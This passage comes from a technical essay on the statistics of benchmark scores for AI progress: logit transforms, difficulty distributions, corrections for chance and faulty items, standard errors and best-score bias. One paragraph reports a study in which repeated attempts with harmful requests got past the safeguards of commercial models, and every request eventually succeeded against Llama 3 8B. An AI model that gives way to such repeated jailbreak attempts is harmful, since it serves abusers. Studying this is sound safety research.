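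The main danger is in comparing rates between benchmarks. If ability grows by one logit a year, a benchmark with s = 1 gains about 0.86 logits a year near the middle of its scale, and one with s = 3 gains 0.49. An analyst comparing the two rates would conclude that progress was 75% faster in the first subject, although it was the same in both. Ho and colleagues avoid this particular error by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark, which accounts for the shrinkage.

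If the items have a common discrimination a other than 1, the slope is a/√(1+0.346a²s²). When a and s are large, the slope approaches 1.7/s, so it depends only on the spread in difficulty, as it does when a model always or never solves each item.

A bell-shaped spread of item difficulty can also leave the logit exactly linear. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) reviews a result by Wang and Louis (2003), who derived what they called the bridge distribution. Averaging logistic curves over this distribution gives another logistic curve, with its slope multiplied by a factor φ between 0 and 1. The distribution's variance is (π²/3)(1/φ²−1), so a slope of one half corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 logits, close to the normal case. Because a straight line in logits is compatible with a wide spread of difficulty, it isn't evidence that the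 items are alike or that the slope is 1.

### Evenly spread difficulties

Now suppose that difficulties are spread evenly from −10 to 10 logits. The average of the item curves has an exact formula:

p = (1/20)·ln((1+e^(θ+10))/(1+e^(θ−10)))

Except near the ends of the range, this is almost the same as p = 0.5 + θ/20, so each unit of ability adds about 5 percentage points. The table shows a series of models whose ability rises by 2 units a year.

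| Year | Ability | Accuracy | Gain in points | Logit | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | | 0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 60.0% | 10.0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 70.0% | 10.0 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 6 | 79.9% | 9.9 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 8 | 89.4% | 9.5 | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 96.5% | 7.2 | 3.33 | 1.20 |

Progress in percentage points is steady for four years and slows in the fifth, but in logits it appears to accelerate throughout. The logit gain in the fourth year is 1.8 times the gain in the first, and the gain in the fifth is almost three times as large. Using logits to remove the flattening near 100% creates this acceleration, because the flattening is almost absent until the last year.

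Accuracy doesn't flatten until the model reaches the end of the difficulty range, because before then the benchmark still has items near the model's level. Below 50%, the error reverses and steady progress looks like a slowdown. As ability rises from −10 to 0, the yearly gains shrink from 1.20 logits to 0.41. If models start near 0% on a benchmark and end near 100%, steady progress would therefore look like a slowdown followed by a surge.

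Accuracy data alone can't show whether ability is growing steadily or accelerating. A series of scores that rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80% fits steady growth if the items' difficulties are evenly spread, but accelerating growth if the items are all equally difficult. A straight line in percentage points is therefore a reason to check how difficulty varies across items before converting to logits.

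The width of the difficulty range matters as much as its evenness. If difficulties were spread evenly from −1 to 1, their standard deviation would be 0.58 logits, and the approximate formula would give a slope of 0.95. The benchmark would behave almost as if all its items were equally difficult, so the logit would be a good choice.

### Easy and hard items with few in between

Some benchmarks combine easy and hard items and have few of medium difficulty. This can happen when developers merge two older test sets, or add a hard section to a benchmark that models have nearly solved. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −4 and half have a difficulty of 4.

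| Ability | Accuracy | Gain in points | Logit | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6% | | −2.76 | |
| −4 | 25% | 19 | −1.10 | 1.66 |
| −2 | 44% | 19 | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 50% | 6 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 56% | 6 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 75% | 19 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 94% | 19 | 2.76 | 1.66 |

Ability again grows at a constant rate, but progress seems to stall around 50% and then surge. Near 50%, models solve nearly all the easy items and fail nearly all the hard ones, so additional ability has little effect on the score. At an ability of 0, the slope of the logit is only 0.07.

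Percentage points are misleading here too, but less so than logits. The largest gain is about three times the smallest in points and seven times in logits. Accuracy stalls near the share of easy items, so a benchmark with 30% easy items would stall near 30%. An analyst who sees a plateau should check whether the models at that level all solve roughly the same items. If they do, a lack of medium-difficulty items may explain the plateau.

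### METR's task suite

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a task suite that resembles the evenly spread case. It consists of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has estimated how long skilled people take to complete each one. To measure a model's time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

P(success) = 1/(1+e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

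Here t is the human completion time of a task, and h is the model's time horizon, the human completion time at which it succeeds half the time. This is the logistic item curve with ln h as ability, ln t as difficulty and α as discrimination. Unlike most benchmarks, the suite has a measure of difficulty, human completion time, that doesn't come from AI models' results.

Completion times in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model's raw score, the share of tasks it completes, rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its time horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, going from 0 to 100% would take about 17 doublings, or a roughly 100,000-fold increase in time horizon.

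Suppose a series of models continued to gain 6 points per doubling, and their time horizons doubled twice a year:

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Logit | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | | −0.16 | |
| 1 | 58% | 12 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 70% | 12 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 82% | 12 | 1.52 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 94% | 12 | 2.75 | 1.24 |

Measured in logits, progress would appear 2.6 times as fast in the fourth year as in the first, although the doubling time never changed. The same applies to comparisons between individual models. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, a difference of 1.3 doublings or about 8 points. That gain would be 0.32 logits from a starting score of 50%, but 0.85 logits from 85%.

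The near-linear relation mainly reflects the mix of tasks in the suite rather than a property of AI. METR computes the score and the time horizon from the same results, and when every model attempts every task, the total score contains almost all the information used to compute the horizon. A suite with the same tasks in different proportions would produce a different curve. The relation bends at a score of about 25%, where very short tasks give way to longer ones. The suite has somewhat too few very short tasks for the range of lengths they cover, so each doubling of the time horizon adds fewer points below that score. Whether this change in composition contributed to the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024 is disputed.

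Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line in log time, or estimating success rates separately around each task length, leaves the exponential growth in time horizons largely intact, so the logistic curve is not responsible for the relation either. The growth is exponential because log completion times are evenly spread and raw scores rise roughly linearly over time.

Percentage points are not necessarily the best scale for all software tasks. Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified appear to follow a lognormal distribution. If log completion time again measures difficulty, Bliss's argument applies, and a steady rise in log time horizon would raise the probit of the score approximately linearly. This conclusion and the one favoring percentage points both assume that each doubling of task length is an equal step in ability.

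### Measured difficulties on current benchmarks

Few benchmarks come with human completion times, so researchers usually estimate item difficulties from the results of many AI models. The broadest survey, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and agentic tasks. For 21 of them, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models of 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters up to 32 times on each item. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used published results for larger commercial models. They then fitted the Rasch model, with a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions.

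To describe the shape of each distribution, they rescaled difficulties so that the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1. They then computed how far items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. This distance was at least 0.10 on 10 of the 25 benchmarks. The largest distances were 0.178 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 0.164 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The distance was 0.080 on GPQA Diamond and 0.036 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

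A bell curve that fills the range with three standard deviations on each side of its centre has a distance of about 0.12 from an even spread. A roughly normal distribution would therefore have a value near 0.10, so such a value isn't by itself a reason to avoid the logit. The larger values suggest that items bunch more tightly or lean towards one end. CORE-Bench Hard's items look close to evenly spread, but there are only 45 of them.

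Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps, ranges of difficulty that contain no items. They prove that if a model improves only at difficulties within a gap, no number of repeated runs is certain to reveal the improvement. This is an extreme version of the stall between easy and hard items, where ability still had a small effect on both groups. The largest gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range on 8 of the 25 benchmarks. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the five largest gaps together covered about half of the range.

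The AIME result is weaker evidence of an uneven design than it seems, because each edition has only 30 problems, and 30 difficulties drawn at random from an even spread would leave about 46% of the range in the five largest gaps. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that gaps depend on the number of items, but they argue that a small benchmark still can't register progress within its gaps. Larger benchmarks provide better evidence. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the five largest gaps cover 42% of the range, compared with about 13% expected by chance. How much gaps would distort a trend depends on where they are. A gap in the middle of the distribution can make scores stall, while one next to a few unusually hard items affects only the last few points.

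To fill gaps in difficulty, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items to a target difficulty. Adding three such items reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39% on eight benchmarks. They also released longer versions of several mathematics tests, including a version of AIME 2024 with 50 problems instead of 30. Difficulty is spread more evenly in these versions, so a given gain in ability adds a different number of points and logits than on the original. Switching versions partway through a trend could therefore show a change of pace even if the models were improving at the same rate.

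The rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 makes these results harder to use for judging the logit, because it preserves the shape of a distribution but removes its width. Without the width, we can't tell whether the slope is close to 1 or far below it. The same even spread could run from −1 to 1, where the logit works well, or from −10 to 10, where it creates an acceleration. Sun and colleagues have published their difficulty estimates, so an analyst can check each benchmark they cover.

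*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how widely item difficulty varies on a few older benchmarks. It uses results from 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of language models with up to 1 billion parameters on 37,682 multiple-choice questions. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. If discrimination averages about 1, the formula for normally distributed difficulties gives slopes of 0.99 and 0.95. On this evidence, the logit would understate progress only slightly on either benchmark.

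That conclusion is limited because the study's models are tiny by current standards and because Truong and colleagues estimated difficulty from the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, not from whether its answer was right. Small models often give moderate probabilities to several options, which probably makes items look more alike in difficulty than they would if accuracies were compared. The study has no comparable figures for the hard mathematics and coding benchmarks on which analysts now compare leading models.

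Truong and colleagues' method failed to find a predictable trend in ability on BoolQ and two other benchmarks, which they attribute to the similarity of the questions. Nearly all the questions have about the same difficulty and discrimination, so each adds little information about which model is better. The uniformity that best justifies the logit can therefore also leave a benchmark barely able to separate the models being compared. On more varied benchmarks, Truong and colleagues predict accuracy by averaging the curves of individual items, which avoids assuming that the average is itself logistic.

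### A long tail of very hard items

Difficulties can also be lopsided, with a small number of items far harder than the rest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which studies models that make many attempts at each problem and need only one success. If a model solves a problem with chance q on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1−q)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate across a whole benchmark shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k.

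Schaeffer and colleagues examined 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia language models, and 159 harmful requests that researchers had used to attack the safeguards of leading commercial models. Each problem and request followed the exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average, because success rates differed so much between items. The easy items are soon solved, and the average then depends on items with tiny success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b requires the density of success rates q near zero to be proportional to q^(b−1). Only Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had a curve that fell faster than a power law. Every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no long tail of resistant items.

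The study concerns repeated attempts by one model, but the same distribution also affects comparisons between models. When q is near zero, its logit is close to ln(q), so the share of items with a logit below −x falls off as e^(−bx). Suppose better models gain the same number of logits on every item. Once a model has solved most of the benchmark, its remaining errors come mainly from the tail. If b is less than 1, a further gain of Δ logits on every item multiplies the error rate by e^(−bΔ), so the benchmark's logit rises by only bΔ. With b = 0.3, for example, the benchmark's logit would rise by only 0.3 for each logit gained on every item.

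With normally distributed difficulties, the slope returns towards 1 once models are far above almost all the items, but with this kind of tail the slope stays at b for as long as the tail continues. The length of the tail is uncertain because a success rate below one in 10,000 is hard to distinguish from zero in 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore infer the shape at the lowest rates from a fitted distribution. So a slow rise in logits above 90% accuracy could mean that ability is growing slowly, or that the last few items are much harder than the others.

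## Preparing scores near chance, near the ceiling and at 0 or 100%

Scores above 90% are also hard to measure precisely on the logit scale, because they depend on a few wrong answers. A model that fails 2 of 200 items has a logit of 4.60. With one more failure its logit would be 4.18, and with one fewer, 5.29. Multiple-choice scores just above chance are just as sensitive to a few answers, and scores of 0 and 100% have no finite logit. Before comparing rates, an analyst therefore needs the number of items, the chance level, the ceiling, a standard error for each logit, and a rule for scores with no finite logit.

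### The error of a single score

Suppose that a benchmark's n items are a random sample from a larger pool, and that a model would solve a share p of that pool. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the accuracy, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in accuracy changes the logit by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the standard error of the logit is

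SE = 1/√(np(1−p))

This equals √(1/right + 1/wrong), where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The smaller of the two numbers therefore accounts for most of the error. With 200 items, the errors are:

| Accuracy | Error in points | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 |

Near the ceiling, sampling error shrinks in percentage points but grows in logits. A benchmark would need about 5,050 items to estimate the logit of a 99% score as precisely as it could estimate the logit of a 50% score with 200 items.

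The same reversal appears in published results. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 73.2% with a standard error of 3.2 points, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% with a standard error of 2 points. Grok 4's standard error is smaller in points but slightly larger in logits, at 0.18 compared with 0.16.

Errors in transformed scores grow near 0 and 100%, at a rate that depends on their cause. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* converts scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section, into values on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A score of 50% becomes 161.6 ± 0.75, and 95% becomes 176 ± 4. The calculation assumes that scores scatter by the same number of percentage points at every level, although the post notes that they tend to scatter less near the ends. If the scatter shrank as the binomial formula implies, the error at 95% would be about 1.7 instead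 of 4.

### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice benchmark, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is

p = k + (1−k)c

Solving for k gives k = (p−c)/(1−c) and 1−k = (1−p)/(1−c). The odds k/(1−k) are therefore (p−c)/(1−p), and the corrected logit is

ln((p−c)/(1−p))

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) derives the same formula from an item curve that starts at c instead of zero. Applying it to a whole test requires assuming that all items are equally difficult. Kearns used it on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and corrected each separately because the number of answer options ranged from 2 to 19.

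The correction also changes the standard error. Multiplying the error of p by the slope of the new formula gives

SE = ((1−c)/(p−c)) · √(p/(n(1−p)))

For a benchmark with 1,000 four-option items, this gives:

| Accuracy | Uncorrected logit | Error | Corrected logit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | −0.94 | 0.07 | −3.18 | 0.49 |
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.06 | −1.39 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
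| 80% | 1.39 | 0.08 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.15 | 2.64 | 0.15 |

The small uncorrected errors near chance are misleading because they reflect how precisely the test measured accuracy, and most of that accuracy comes from guessing. At 28% accuracy, only 4% of the items count as known, and the test measures that share imprecisely.

Leaving chance uncorrected also changes the apparent speed of progress. The uncorrected logit rises only k/p times as fast as the corrected one. This ratio is close to zero near chance and approaches 1 near the ceiling, so steady progress looks like an acceleration. The next table shows a series of models whose corrected logit rises by exactly 1 every year:

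| Year | Corrected logit | Accuracy | Uncorrected logit | Uncorrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 28.6% | −0.92 | |
| 1 | −2 | 33.9% | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 45.2% | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 79.8% | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2 | 91.1% | 2.32 | 0.95 |

An analyst who skipped the correction would conclude that progress had almost quadrupled in speed. Skipping it would also make early progress look slower on a multiple-choice test than on an open-ended one.

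The correction treats partial knowledge as if it were full knowledge of fewer items. If a model can rule out two of the four options on every item and then guesses, it scores 50%, which the formula converts to k = 1/3. The corrected logit is much more sensitive to c when the score is near chance. Raising c from 25% to 26% lowers the corrected logit of an 80% score by 0.02 and that of a 28% score by 0.41.

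Scores at or below chance, which have no corrected logit, can come from bad luck. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 28% would score below 25% about one time in six. Averaging more runs doesn't help when the cause is systematic, as with the formatting errors on this benchmark. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs by Epoch AI, the same score a model would get if it guessed every answer and formatted 60% of them correctly. For such a model the true floor is below 25%, and the score provides little information about its knowledge of science.

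### Correcting for faulty items

At the other end of the scale, suppose that a share u of the items is sound and that any answer to the others counts as wrong. A model that solves a share k of the sound items has an accuracy of p = uk. Its odds on the sound items are k/(1−k) = p/(u−p), so the corrected logit is

ln(p/(u−p))

If 5% of the items are faulty, the ceiling u is 0.95. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 93% is then a gain of 0.95 logits, compared with 0.39 without the correction. The corrected gain is larger because it counts only failures on sound items, which drop from 5% of the benchmark to 2%, while the uncorrected gain counts all failures, which drop from 10% to 7%.

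If auditors have identified the faulty items, the standard error is √(1/(np) + 1/(n(u−p))), which again depends mostly on the smaller count. With 1,000 items, the errors are 0.15 at 90% and 0.23 at 93%. Uncertainty about the ceiling can matter more. The table shows how the size of the same gain depends on u:

| Assumed ceiling | Gain from 90 to 93% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 |
| 98% | 0.50 |
| 96% | 0.73 |
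| 95% | 0.95 |
| 94% | 1.42 |

A benchmark that has faulty items and allows correct guesses needs both corrections, which combine to ln((p−c)/(u−p)). This is the ordinary logit of the score p after p is rescaled to run from 0 at chance (c) to 1 at the ceiling (u). Epoch AI rescales scores this way for its capabilities index, according to *Included benchmarks*, but applies the upper correction only to benchmarks with a known error rate.

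Recent audits have found a wide range of benchmark error rates. Stanford AI Lab notes that earlier research put GSM8K's error rate as high as 5%. The rate was far higher on the old version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The old ceiling on Tiers 1-3 was about 57%, so a raw score of 40% corresponds to about 70% of the sound problems. This adjustment changes the logit from −0.41 to 0.86.

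Estimates of u can also change during an audit. A month before the update, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* stated that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. For a model with a raw score of 50%, this revision raises the corrected logit from about 1.1 to 1.8.

The ceiling in the formula should be the score that a fully capable model would get, which isn't always the share of sound tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Subtracting these shares from 100% would put the ceiling at 66 to 73%, yet the best model passes 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. But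 these tasks make up only 4.1% of the benchmark in the first review and 9.4% in the second. Subtracting only the other broken tasks would still put the ceiling at about 75 to 77%, so the model must also pass some tasks with overly strict tests or poor instructions.

Without an audit, the highest score so far gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score in September 2026, 95.45%, and Grok 4.6 scored 94.70%. The gap between them is 0.16 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 0.87 if it is 96%. Setting the ceiling u to the top score would give the leading model an infinite logit.

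Where results for individual items are available, it is better to remove or relabel the faulty items and rescore every model. A correction with a single value of u can't change how models rank, even though errors in a benchmark can affect some models more than others. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after the revision.

Statistical methods can reduce the work of finding faulty items. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks to flag likely errors. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The unflagged errors still affect the ceiling. If the method flagged 5% of a benchmark's items and these rates held, about 6.9% of all items would be faulty, and two fifths of those would be unflagged. Stewart (2026) announced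 in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had begun to audit other organisations' benchmarks, so more estimates may become available.

### Scores of 0 and 100%

A perfect score gives infinite odds, and a score of zero gives the logarithm of zero. A common remedy is to add a small number to the counts of right and wrong answers before taking the logit. Analysts usually add 0.5 or 1:

| Perfect score on | Logit after adding 0.5 | Logit after adding 1 |
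|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 3.71 | 3.04 |
| 100 items | 5.30 | 4.62 |
| 200 items | 5.99 | 5.30 |
| 1,000 items | 7.60 | 6.91 |

For a perfect score, adding 1 instead of 0.5 to the counts of correct and incorrect answers lowers the logit by about 0.69, and so does halving the length of the test. The logit therefore depends more on the test's length and the analyst's choice of constant than on the model. Two models with perfect scores on tests of 100 and 1,000 items would appear to differ by 2.3 logits. Clipping scores to a maximum of 99.9% avoids this dependence on length, but it gives a perfect score a logit of 6.91 even on a 20-item test.

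Adding either 0.5 or 1 makes little difference to scores far from 0 and 100%. Adding 0.5 is better justified statistically because it removes most of the logit's bias in small samples. Adding 1 pulls scores further towards 50%.

The method is riskier on small groups of items. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. They split the results by the user's communication style and added 0.5 to the counts of successes and failures in each group. The hardest type of test had 191 cases across 24 styles, or about eight per style, and several small models failed every case in some groups. With eight cases, no successes gives a logit of −2.83 and one success gives −1.61, so a single lucky answer raises the logit by 1.2. For a model that fails everything, the logit varies between styles only because the groups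 differ in size. Harfi and colleagues note that a flat fitted line can mean either steady performance or uniform failure.

The standard error of a perfect score on 200 items, calculated from the adjusted counts, is about 1.4 logits, ten times the error at a score of 50%. Reporting a bound is more informative. If a model's true accuracy were below 98.5%, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 200 items right. A perfect score is good evidence that the logit is at least 4.2, but it sets no upper limit.

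### Repeated runs and evaluation settings

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same items. The binomial formula already includes this variation if each item's result is independent. Its variance, p(1−p)/n, has two parts. The first, V/n, comes from the choice of items, where V is again the variance across items of the model's chance of answering correctly. The second, (p(1−p)−V)/n, comes from randomness within a single run. Averaging K runs divides only the second part by K.

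Suppose again that a model solves half the items 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. On 200 items, the error of its logit is 0.14 with one run and 0.09 with 16 runs, and more runs would hardly reduce it. It's best to average the accuracies of the runs before taking the logit, because a single perfect run would make the average of the logits infinite.

Scores can vary more between runs than the binomial formula implies. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 0.88 logits. Their standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.7 from the formula, which also includes variation from the choice of tasks. This is probably because a language model marks the answers and writes new marking criteria for each run. If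 the criteria are stricter in some runs, scores on many tasks fall together, so the results are not independent.

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, and its scores are more stable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. An error of 1.5 points is 0.06 logits at 50% accuracy and 0.17 at 90%.

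Scores vary with how evaluators set up a test, and more runs do not remove this variation. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration, a range of 0.34 logits before any correction for guessing. Epoch AI measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose developer had reported 65%, a gap of 0.54 logits after the correction. A trend that combines scores from several evaluators can therefore contain jumps as large as the difference between two models.

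### Comparing models on the same items

For two models tested on different items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Models in a trend have usually answered the same items and tend to fail the same ones. An unusually hard selection of items then lowers both scores, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than this formula gives.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the paired alternative for accuracy. It takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. For a difference in logits, the variance is

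SE_A² + SE_B² − 2(p_AB − p_A·p_B)/(n·p_A(1−p_A)·p_B(1−p_B))

where p_AB is the share of items that both models solve. Suppose that model A solves 80% of 1,000 items, model B solves 85%, and both solve 77%. B is ahead by 0.35 logits. The standard error is 0.12 if the analyst ignores the pairing and 0.07 otherwise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it increases precision at no cost. The benefit depends on how much the items differ, though. If they were all equally difficult and each model's failures were random, the last term would be zero on average.

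Results for individual items can also recover a gain in ability that the benchmark's logit understates. In the example, B alone solves 80 items and A alone solves 30. Under Rasch's model, when only one of the two solves an item, the odds that it is B are e^(θ_B−θ_A), whatever the item's difficulty. The difference in ability is therefore about ln(80/30), or 0.98 logits, with a standard error of 0.21. The benchmark's logit rises by only about a third as much. The estimate assumes that the items have the same discrimination, neither model guesses, and luck affects the two models independently.

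Groups of similar items reduce precision, because ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about different passages. If any two results in a group of ten have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large as the binomial formula gives, and the standard error is two thirds larger. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this kind of calculation assumes the same correlation within every group. It recommends checking the result against an estimate made directly from the data, since a disagreement suggests that some groups are more repetitive than others.

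### The bias of the best score

Many charts of AI progress show only the best score to date. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, because the record-holding model was often lucky as well as good. In the 23 runs of the same configuration on LiveMCPBench, the best score was 0.38 logits above the average.

The bias grows with the number of scores. Suppose that several models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and that chance makes single-run scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of two would score 90.8% on average, and the best of 20 would score 92.8%. If evaluators tested two models one year and 20 the next, the record would rise by about 0.26 logits without any progress. A lucky record also stands until another model beats it, so an apparent plateau can follow an exaggerated jump.

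Choosing the best of several settings for one model has a similar effect. To capture the upper end of each model's capabilities, Epoch AI takes its highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning and the hosting company. That is reasonable if the settings affect performance, but a model with more recorded settings is also more likely to get a high score by chance.

Developers can add to the bias by publishing only their better results. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The problem may be smaller on standard tests. Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores for Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each within one standard error of its own.

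Evaluators can remove the bias from luck by running the leading model again and using only the new score, because that score wasn't used to select the model. If they can't run it again, fitting a trend to all comparable models is safer than fitting one only to the record-setting scores.

### Transforming scores or fitting a curve

Once the scores are ready, an analyst can either fit a line to their logits or fit a curve to the untransformed scores. In the line fit, less precise logits should get less weight. The usual weight is 1/SE², which equals np(1−p) for an uncorrected logit, so a score of 99% gets about 4% of the weight of a score of 50% on the same test.

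These weights have two drawbacks. First, they depend on the measured score, which includes luck. If two models both have a true accuracy of 95%, and one scores 93% and the other 97% on 200 items, the lower score gets more than twice the weight of the higher one. Calculating the weights from the fitted line instead of the scores avoids this. Second, the weights ignore real differences between models. If models typically lie 0.3 logits from the trend for reasons other than sampling, the variance of each point increases by 0.09. On 200 items, a score of 50% should then get about 5 times the weight of a score of 99%, instead of 25 times.

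A simpler option is to drop extreme scores, or to exclude models with too few scores away from the extremes. Epoch AI's capability indexes for single domains, such as mathematics, include a model only if it scores between 5 and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. These limits apply after correction for chance and known errors, so on a four-option test without faulty items they correspond to raw scores of about 29% and 96%. The general index requires four scores between 10 and 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that meets this requirement keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 100%.

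Dropping scores near the ceiling can bias a trend. A model with a true accuracy of 96% would score 95% or lower on 200 items about 28% of the time. Dropping scores above 95% would keep only those unlucky results, which understate the model's ability. The cutoff would also tend to remove the newest models from the trend.

Fitting a curve avoids both smoothing and cutoffs. The analyst assumes that the corrected logit x follows a straight line in time or log compute, which implies an accuracy of

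p = c + (u−c)/(1+e^(−x))

The fitted line is then the one that makes the observed numbers of right answers most likely under the binomial distribution. Perfect scores and scores below chance need no special treatment, because the curve gives them a definite probability. Here c and u are fixed in advance, whereas some scaling studies estimate them along with the curve.

The binomial fit attributes all scatter around the curve to sampling, so it understates uncertainty when models differ for other reasons, and it gives benchmarks with many questions too much influence. Epoch AI's general index instead uses a beta distribution, which describes scores between 0 and 1 and lets each benchmark have its own amount of noise. The noise is proportional to √(p(1−p)), as in the binomial case. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999.

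Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a fit that minimises the squared difference between observed and predicted scores. This method is easy to use and doesn't require the number of items. But a given change in ability changes the predicted score very little near the ends of the curve, so extreme scores have almost no influence on the fit. A score of 50% effectively gets about 640 times the weight of a score of 99%, compared with 25 times under the binomial formula.

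To compare these options, suppose that scores on a 200-item benchmark with no guessing or faulty items are 50%, 82%, 95% and 100% in four successive years. These scores are consistent with a constant rate of 1.5 logits a year, which would give true accuracies of 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%.

| Method | Estimated rate in logits per year |
|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to both counts, weight all years equally | 1.94 |
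| Add 1 to both counts, weight all years equally | 1.73 |
| Add 0.5 to both counts, weight by precision | 1.51 |
| Leave out the perfect score | 1.47 |
| Fit a curve by least squares | 1.52 |
| Fit a curve with the binomial distribution | 1.60 |

The two methods that treat the perfect score as an ordinary logit give the highest rates, and they differ only because they add different constants. The other four give rates from 1.47 to 1.60. The binomial fit is usually the best choice when the number of items is known and most of the scatter comes from sampling. If the scores vary more than sampling would explain, a beta distribution or a similar model is better.

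Transforming first is still convenient for methods that require a linear relationship. Kearns did so because the software for the planned analysis couldn't fit the curve directly. This limited the comparison with an analysis of raw scores, because standard likelihood-based measures of fit aren't comparable between transformed and untransformed data. The transform does little harm if the corrected scores lie between 10 and 90% and the benchmark has several hundred items. With 500 items and no guessing, the standard error over that range is at most 0.15 logits.

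## Estimating and comparing rates of progress over time

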